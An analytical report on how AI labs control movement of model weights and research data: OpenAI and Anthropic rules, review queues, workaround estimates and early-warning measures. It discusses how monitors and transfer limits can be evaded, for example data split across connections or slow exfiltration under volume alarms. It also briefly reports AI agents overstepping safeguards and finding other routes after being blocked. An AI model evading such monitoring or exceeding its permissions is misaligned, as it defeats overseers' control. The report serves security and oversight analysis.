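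In October OpenAI barred live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The models now train on stored copies and simulated versions of websites. Storing a copy is in effect a low-to-high transfer that staff make once, in advance, instead of leaving a connection open. Stored copies should work well for pages that rarely change. A researcher whose experiment needs the current version of a website will have to wait for a new copy or change the experiment.

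OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public use. During research, the model stays isolated. When staff start using it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The fullest press account is a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

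The review therefore covers a model's change of stage, not each file that the model or its users later move. After the review, staff who use the model don't need approval for each connection. The company monitors everything the model does at that stage, especially for attempts to take data out or send confidential information to the wrong place. Employees who use Codex, its coding agent, must normally also use a tool that flags risky actions and returns them to the user. This should cause much less waiting than sending each request to a human reviewer, but the company relies on monitoring to catch what nobody approved in advance.

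The table summarizes the published rules. It leaves out how long approvals take, because neither company has said.

| Lab and rule | Who or what it binds | What needs approval | Published exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two-party authorization | Anyone seeking access to weights | Each grant of access | None |
| Anthropic, approved software only | Employees' computers | New programs | None |
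| Anthropic, bandwidth limit | Data leaving environments that hold weights | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, project compartments | Employees | Joining a project | None |
| OpenAI, offline by default | Internal systems | Any internet connection | Connections with explicit approval |
| OpenAI, offline training | Advanced models in training | Not stated | Stored and simulated websites serve as substitutes |
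| OpenAI, review between stages | Models | Moving to staff use or public release | None |

Other companies have published less about their procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, found that 11 developers' policies cover weight security, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels modeled on RAND's, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels specify how strong the protection should be, but not who has to approve copying the weights.

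### How much the rules slow people down

There is little direct evidence of friction inside labs, and most of it concerns OpenAI. The best staff account is in the 2025 Financial Times report. According to Maginative's summary of the report, some employees found the secrecy rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with them said.

All-or-nothing access can weaken security as well as slow work. If a colleague needs one result from a project, the manager must either refuse or admit the colleague to the whole project. A manager who wants the work finished will often admit the colleague, and the project will come to include many people who needed very little of it. OpenAI later refined its rules after staff struggled with them, but kept the principle of separate compartments. The published accounts don't explain what it changed, so they can't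 be used to judge how well the changes worked.

OpenAI's own statements from August 2026 are stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate delays to its research. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then considered the other jobs one at a time. A significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting in August.

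The monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of the amount the monitored models used. When the system flags a probable breach of an important boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A researcher could therefore lose a long run to a false alarm that nobody resolved in time, though OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens.

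The statement describes effects on projects and computers, but it doesn't separate the effects of the transfer rules from those of the other safeguards. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time partly to improve its monitoring, so a researcher whose project stopped during those weeks was not necessarily waiting to move data.

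Staff predictions of friction have been less reliable than these reports. Lab employees had insisted that training without the internet was nearly infeasible, according to Ammon News. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said in October 2026 that separating data centers from the internet would mean embedding research teams in them, "in Iowa or wherever else", and doubted that the benefit justified this for one company acting alone. Yet the Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, carried by KSL, reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred.

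But Adler was describing a stricter arrangement than OpenAI's rule, which keeps models in training off the live internet. The published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI's researchers have had to move to a data center. Adler's objection could still prove right for the fully isolated networks that RAND associates with level 5. The resumption shows that the company found offline training workable, but it isn't known how much slower or worse that training is.

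No lab appears to have published data on how often its staff work around transfer rules, why they do so, or how long any approval takes. The remark about weights on laptops is the closest thing to a report of a tolerated habit, and the rules of the time may have allowed those laptops. As with retyping in the military, the lack of reports is weak evidence that staff don't use workarounds.

### How conditions differ from the military's

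A lab's biggest advantage over the military is that one company usually owns both sides of the boundary, so the same company loses if research slows down or if somebody steals the weights. In the military, one unit bears the delay of an approval while many others share the risk. A lab's managers can weigh slower research against the risk of theft and change a rule the same day. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code faster than the military offered a safer way to use flash drives, which took fifteen months.

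The drawback of single ownership is that nobody outside the company can refuse a bad exception. A chief executive who wants a model released this month may also be the person who decides whether its security is adequate. Outside testing helps somewhat. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. But a company can usually choose whether to invite such testers. Many labs also rent computers from cloud companies, so a lab may control the weights while another company controls the building they are stored in.

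AI labs have fewer boundaries to manage than the military does. They don't have to divide information among 45 allies, and they can run a single transfer service from the start instead of consolidating hundreds of devices later. Compartments reduce this advantage because each closed project is a small security domain. A researcher who works on three of them may have trouble using a result from one in another, much as people in military special access programs do.

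Labs also employ people who could build a good transfer tool. When a guard rejects a logistics officer's file format, the officer may wait years for a new filter, whereas a lab engineer could write a converter in an afternoon and ask the security team to approve it. The engineer could also write an unapproved tool to bypass the enclave, and would probably do it better than the officer. Moving work to the new environments took OpenAI "substantial engineering work", and the engineers who do this are also in demand for the company's products.

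The military has stronger legal means of controlling its staff than AI labs do. People who handle Secret information have been through a government background investigation, and US law can punish even gross negligence in handling national defense information. Model weights are normally a trade secret, not classified information. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, but the main offense requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. A researcher who copies weights to a laptop to finish an experiment therefore probably commits no crime and risks dismissal at most.

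A researcher whom several rival labs would hire may not fear being fired. A lab may also hesitate to punish someone it can't easily replace, just as junior State Department staff hesitated to challenge a secretary of state. The finding that punishment has only a modest effect on compliance probably applies more directly to labs than to the military, where penalties are harsher.

Competition adds to the pressure on AI labs. Military delays can lead to deaths, but the department won't lose customers to a rival because a document arrives late. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a company post arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI had a reason to stress this, since it was asking rivals to accept common rules, but its description of its own pauses as costly is believable. The pauses also show that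 a lab will sometimes accept a delay that everyone in the company can see, though a researcher's request for a shortcut to save one afternoon may get less scrutiny.

Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. According to a summary of OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before pushing AI past each agreed limit. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the limit lies or how a lab would pass. If common rules also covered the movement of model weights, an outside auditor could ask how many exceptions each company granted and how long its staff waited for approval.

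## Estimating workaround pressure around a weight enclave

In the absence of published figures, a rough forecast can show which conditions would make workarounds common at a lab. It multiplies four inputs:

Expected workarounds per week = researchers × crossings each one wants per week × share delayed past tolerance × chance that another route exists and is used

A crossing is any item, such as a chart or a software package, that a researcher wants to move into or out of the enclave. Tolerance is the longest delay the researcher will accept before looking for another route. The last input combines the chance that a delayed researcher finds another route with the chance that they then use it.

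### A lenient, a middling and a strict rule

The table compares three rules for a hypothetical lab with 500 researchers, and all of its inputs are assumptions. Under the lenient rule, only the weights are in the enclave, and charts and logs can leave freely unless they are unusually large. Under the moderate rule, the code and data for experiments are also in the enclave, and a person reviews anything a filter flags. Under the strict rule, nearly all research moves onto an isolated network, a person reviews most items, and most other routes are closed.

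| | Lenient | Middling | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Crossings each wants per week | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Share delayed past tolerance | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that another route exists and is used | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| **Delayed crossings per week** | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| **Expected workarounds per week** | 10 | 50 | 120 |

The strict rule leads to 12 times as many workarounds as the lenient one, although each delayed researcher is much less likely to use another route under it. That is only about one workaround per researcher per month. The larger problem may be the 4,000 delayed crossings a week, or eight per researcher. Researchers would wait out or give up on most of these. A lab could in theory eliminate workarounds by closing every other route, but its researchers would still face the same delays.

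The strict rule's result also depends on whether the lab found all the other routes. If it missed some, and the chance of using one stayed at 10 percent, there would be 400 workarounds a week.

Doubling any one input doubles the forecast, so the most important input is the one that could realistically change the most. The next table starts from the middling rule and changes one input at a time. The ranges come from the lenient and strict rules, except for the number of researchers.

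| Input changed | Range | Workarounds per week |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 400 to 600 | 40 to 60 |
| Crossings each wants per week | 5 to 20 | 25 to 100 |
| Share delayed past tolerance | 2% to 40% | 10 to 200 |
| Chance that another route exists and is used | 3% to 20% | 15 to 100 |

The share delayed matters most in this example. Different assumptions could change the ranking, but this input is likely to vary widely because a small increase in requests can make a review queue much longer.

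The chance that people use another route is the hardest input to estimate. In the shadow security study, 36 percent of interviewees went outside the rules when blocked. That is a share of people, not of blocked tasks, so someone who did this once counts the same as someone who did it every week. The chance can also jump when one researcher finds a convenient route and tells the rest of the team.

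### Why review queues lengthen suddenly

In the basic model of a queue, requests arrive at random and a reviewer handles them one at a time, with some taking much longer than others. If the reviewer can handle an average of 100 requests a day, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(100 − arrivals) days, where arrivals is the average number of requests submitted per day. The table assumes that review continues around the clock and that researchers will tolerate a delay of four hours, or a sixth of a day. The share of requests that take longer than four hours is e^(−(100 − arrivals)/6).

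| Requests per day | Average time to a decision | Share taking more than four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days (1.2 hours) | 4% |
| 90 | 0.1 days (2.4 hours) | 19% |
| 95 | 0.2 days (4.8 hours) | 43% |
| 99 | 1 day | 85% |

Going from 80 to 95 requests a day, a 19 percent increase, quadruples the average time and raises the share delayed past tolerance about twelvefold. If the chance of using another route stays the same, the number of workarounds rises about 14-fold.

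This happens because a reviewer can't save up idle time. A reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time can use quiet hours to clear the backlog. At 99 percent there are almost no quiet hours, so each backlog lasts until the next one. Above 100 requests a day, the backlog grows until somebody adds capacity or people stop asking.

These times are long-run averages, and at 99 requests a day the queue would take months to become that long. A burst of requests can lengthen it much faster. If researchers submit 150 requests a day for the five days before a deadline, they leave a backlog of 250. A reviewer who normally gets 80 requests a day can clear that in about 12 days, but one who normally gets 95 needs 50 days.

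A real lab would probably have several reviewers, so one difficult request wouldn't hold up all the others. But waiting times would still climb steeply as the team approached capacity.

### How fast the work is growing

AI tools are rapidly increasing how much work each employee produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro's (2026) *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, taken from the company's stock-market prospectus. The two figures may measure different things, because Anthropic didn't specify what counts as a contribution.

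Crossings may not grow in proportion to code, since code that people write and run inside the enclave may never leave it. But even a weak link between the two would matter. Code at 45 times its earlier level has increased by 4,400 percent. If requests had grown by a hundredth of that, or 44 percent, a reviewer who can handle 100 a day and used to get 80 would now get about 115, and the backlog would grow by about 15 every day.

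AI is also taking over more of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work, but a researcher who can direct several experiments at once may still want several times as many results out of the enclave.

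Code review gives the best evidence of what happens when output grows faster than the number of people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The number of pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

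The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. He et al. concluded that the company kept up "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster."

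This was an authorized workaround, because the company itself changed the process. The forecast covers only individuals who go around a rule, so it leaves out workarounds like this one. A lab under similar pressure might keep its transfer rule on paper but approve more and more requests automatically, or have a second approver who clicks "yes" without looking at the request.

Other sources describe the same pressure on reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 percent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, though one of its examples appears to be the company that He and colleagues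 studied. It also describes a company, StrongDM, that instructed its agents that humans must not review code.

Code review is an imperfect comparison for transfer review because people can usually revert bad code after approving it but can't take back a secret that has left the enclave. Security managers should therefore be less willing to cut back on review, even if the same calculation applies to them.

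### What a workaround could carry

The forecast counts a chart and a model's weights as one crossing each, although the consequences of losing them are very different. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per parameter, is about 2 terabytes. Copying it out at 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days. The other sizes in this table are assumptions.

| Item | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Main risk |
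|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 200 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds | Reveals one result |
| Description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds | A rival can copy the method |
| Error log | 50 megabytes | 50 seconds | May contain code or confidential data |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 23 days | A thief can run the model |

Retyping 2 trillion characters at five characters a second would take more than 12,000 years. A researcher who emails charts without permission breaks a rule and may reveal a result or a method, but can't realistically leak the weights that way.

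An unapproved connection is more dangerous, even if someone set it up only to move charts. If it stays open and unmonitored, a thief could use it to copy out the whole model in less than a month, or in about six days if they accept a less precise copy at 4 bits per parameter.

Security staff therefore need to track the total amount of data that leaves as well as the speed. An alarm that goes off above 10 gigabytes a day would miss a 2-terabyte copy sent out evenly over 200 days. It would also miss a faster copy split across several connections if each connection had its own alarm and nobody added up the totals.

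Even a small share of workarounds could create this risk. If one workaround in 1,000 leaves a connection open, that would mean two or three open connections a year under the middling rule and about six under the strict rule. A lab that cut its workarounds from 50 a week to 25 might still be less safe than before if the remaining ones left more connections open.

Low-to-high workarounds need separate treatment because an item's size is a poor indicator of its danger. A small software package from an unapproved source could contain malicious code that opens a connection from inside the enclave.

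### AI agents as users of the rules

AI agents that run experiments also need to move data, and they far outnumber researchers. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

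That is a very low rate, but it still means at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If a person had to review each one, the reviewer in the queue example would have almost seven times as much work as they could handle. A lab with this many agents can't apply a rule designed for people and wait for a human decision each time.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had overstepped safeguards while following routine instructions. If, for illustration, agents found another working route after 1 percent of Anthropic's 21,000 blocks, there would be about 48 workarounds a week, almost as many as the middling rule gives for 500 researchers. The real number could be much lower, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of the blocked actions involved moving data. A low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the screening misses actions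 it should block.

The theories about human rule-breaking may not fit AI agents well. An agent doesn't get tired or worry about losing its job, and it may keep trying long after a person would have stopped. The researcher who gave it the task may never learn how it moved the data across the boundary.

Agents can also make it harder to tell authorized transfers from forbidden ones. If an agent has wider permissions than the researcher who directs it, the researcher can get around a rule by asking the agent for a result. The lab can prevent this by giving an agent no more access than the person responsible for it has, though the agent may then have to stop and wait more often.

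In some ways, agents are easier to supervise than people. A lab can record every action an agent takes, while a person who retypes a number leaves almost no trace. The lab can also change the instructions of thousands of agents in an afternoon, much faster than it can retrain staff.

### Early signs of pressure

Managers who wait for a leak or a confession will learn about workarounds too late. Several measurements should change earlier, though each can mislead.

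| Measurement | What a rise may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exception requests | The standard rule no longer fits the work | People stop asking if they expect a refusal |
| Time to a decision | More people are waiting past their tolerance | It can fall because people have given up on the queue |
| Abandoned requests | People have found another route or dropped the work | Some no longer need the item |
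| New unapproved tools | Someone has installed or built another route | Better scanning finds tools that were already there |
| Approvals without comment | Reviewers are reading less closely | Simple requests may need no comment |

Suppose researchers want to submit 110 requests a day to a reviewer who can handle 100. After a few weeks of long waits, they stop submitting 15 of them. The reviewer now gets 95 a day, and the average turnaround settles at 4.8 hours. The manager sees a slow but stable queue, but 15 crossings a day now either happen through workarounds or don't happen. Counting abandoned requests would reveal only those that people started before giving up, so the manager should also ask a sample of researchers what they no longer bother to request.

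Average times also hide the slow requests, which are the most likely to cause trouble. At 95 requests a day, the slowest tenth take more than 11 hours in the basic model. Requests as a share of capacity are probably the best early warning, because that share can rise from 80 to 90 percent while the average time is still under two and a half hours.

Outsiders could collect these figures too. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have. They are supposed to verify safety practices and monitor measures such as how well the company oversees its agents. Queue times and exception requests would fit into that work, and researchers might speak more openly to an evaluator than to their own security department.

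### Design choices that reduce the pressure

Spare review capacity is the remedy whose benefit is easiest to calculate. If a lab with 95 requests a day raises its capacity from 100 to 120, the average time to clear a request falls from 4.8 hours to just under one hour, and the share taking more than four hours falls from 43 percent to under 2 percent. The extra reviewers will often look idle, which makes it tempting to cut their funding, but that idle time keeps the queue short.

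A lab can also sort requests by what they could carry. If 60 of the 95 daily requests are small charts and logs that software can check, people need to review only 35. Those will probably be harder, but even if each takes twice as long, the average time falls to 1.6 hours. The military's streamlined onboarding of new data flows works similarly.

The code-review study offers some support for automatic checks. The company relied on them much more, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues caution that this is evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, and that such measures miss some defects. The evidence is even weaker for transfers, because a leaked training method may never be discovered. The researchers recommend three steps that would also make sense for an enclave: deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, setting targets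 for how thoroughly people review the rest, and monitoring what people no longer check.

Researchers would need fewer crossings if they could do more of their work inside the enclave. A secure viewer could show charts on a researcher's screen without releasing the files, much as an access CDS does. Halving the number of requests would halve that input to the forecast and cut the average time in the queue from 4.8 hours to less than half an hour. Researchers would still need to take some results out to write papers or brief colleagues.

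Closing unapproved routes reduces the chance that people facing delays will use them, and it's essential for routes big enough to carry weights. The military's 2010 restriction on writing to discs shows that a lab could do this quickly. But if the approved route stays slow, researchers will probably look for smaller routes that are harder for security staff to spot. Closing the large routes is still worthwhile, because a lab is much better off with people retyping numbers than with an unmonitored connection.

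### The case that pressure would stay low

A lab might have very few workarounds. If 500 researchers each want two crossings a week, 0.5 percent of crossings take too long, and people use another route for 5 percent of the slow ones, the forecast is one workaround every four weeks, or 13 a year.

These assumptions are plausible for a rule like Anthropic's bandwidth limit, because growth in the number of charts wouldn't create a queue. Agents could also do more of the analysis inside the enclave and bring out a short summary instead of hundreds of files. If a queue did form, the company could hire reviewers or automate checks.

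The figures on agents partly support this view. If Anthropic blocks only one action in 47,000, most agents rarely run into a barrier. The company in the code-review study handled a threefold increase in pull requests without stopping work, although it did so in part by having people look at less of the code.

The case for low workaround pressure is weaker for an isolated network where people have to approve many transfers. The delays OpenAI reported make it hard to believe that only a very small share of crossings is delayed under the strictest rules, though they don't prove that anyone used a workaround.

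No survey or forecast of security workarounds inside AI labs appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), covered the burden on software developers of reviewing AI-written code. Most respondents reported more pull requests, but the survey did not cover whether people waiting for reviews went around security rules. A lab could get better numbers in a month by logging every request and anonymously asking researchers how long they would wait and what they did the last time a request took longer.
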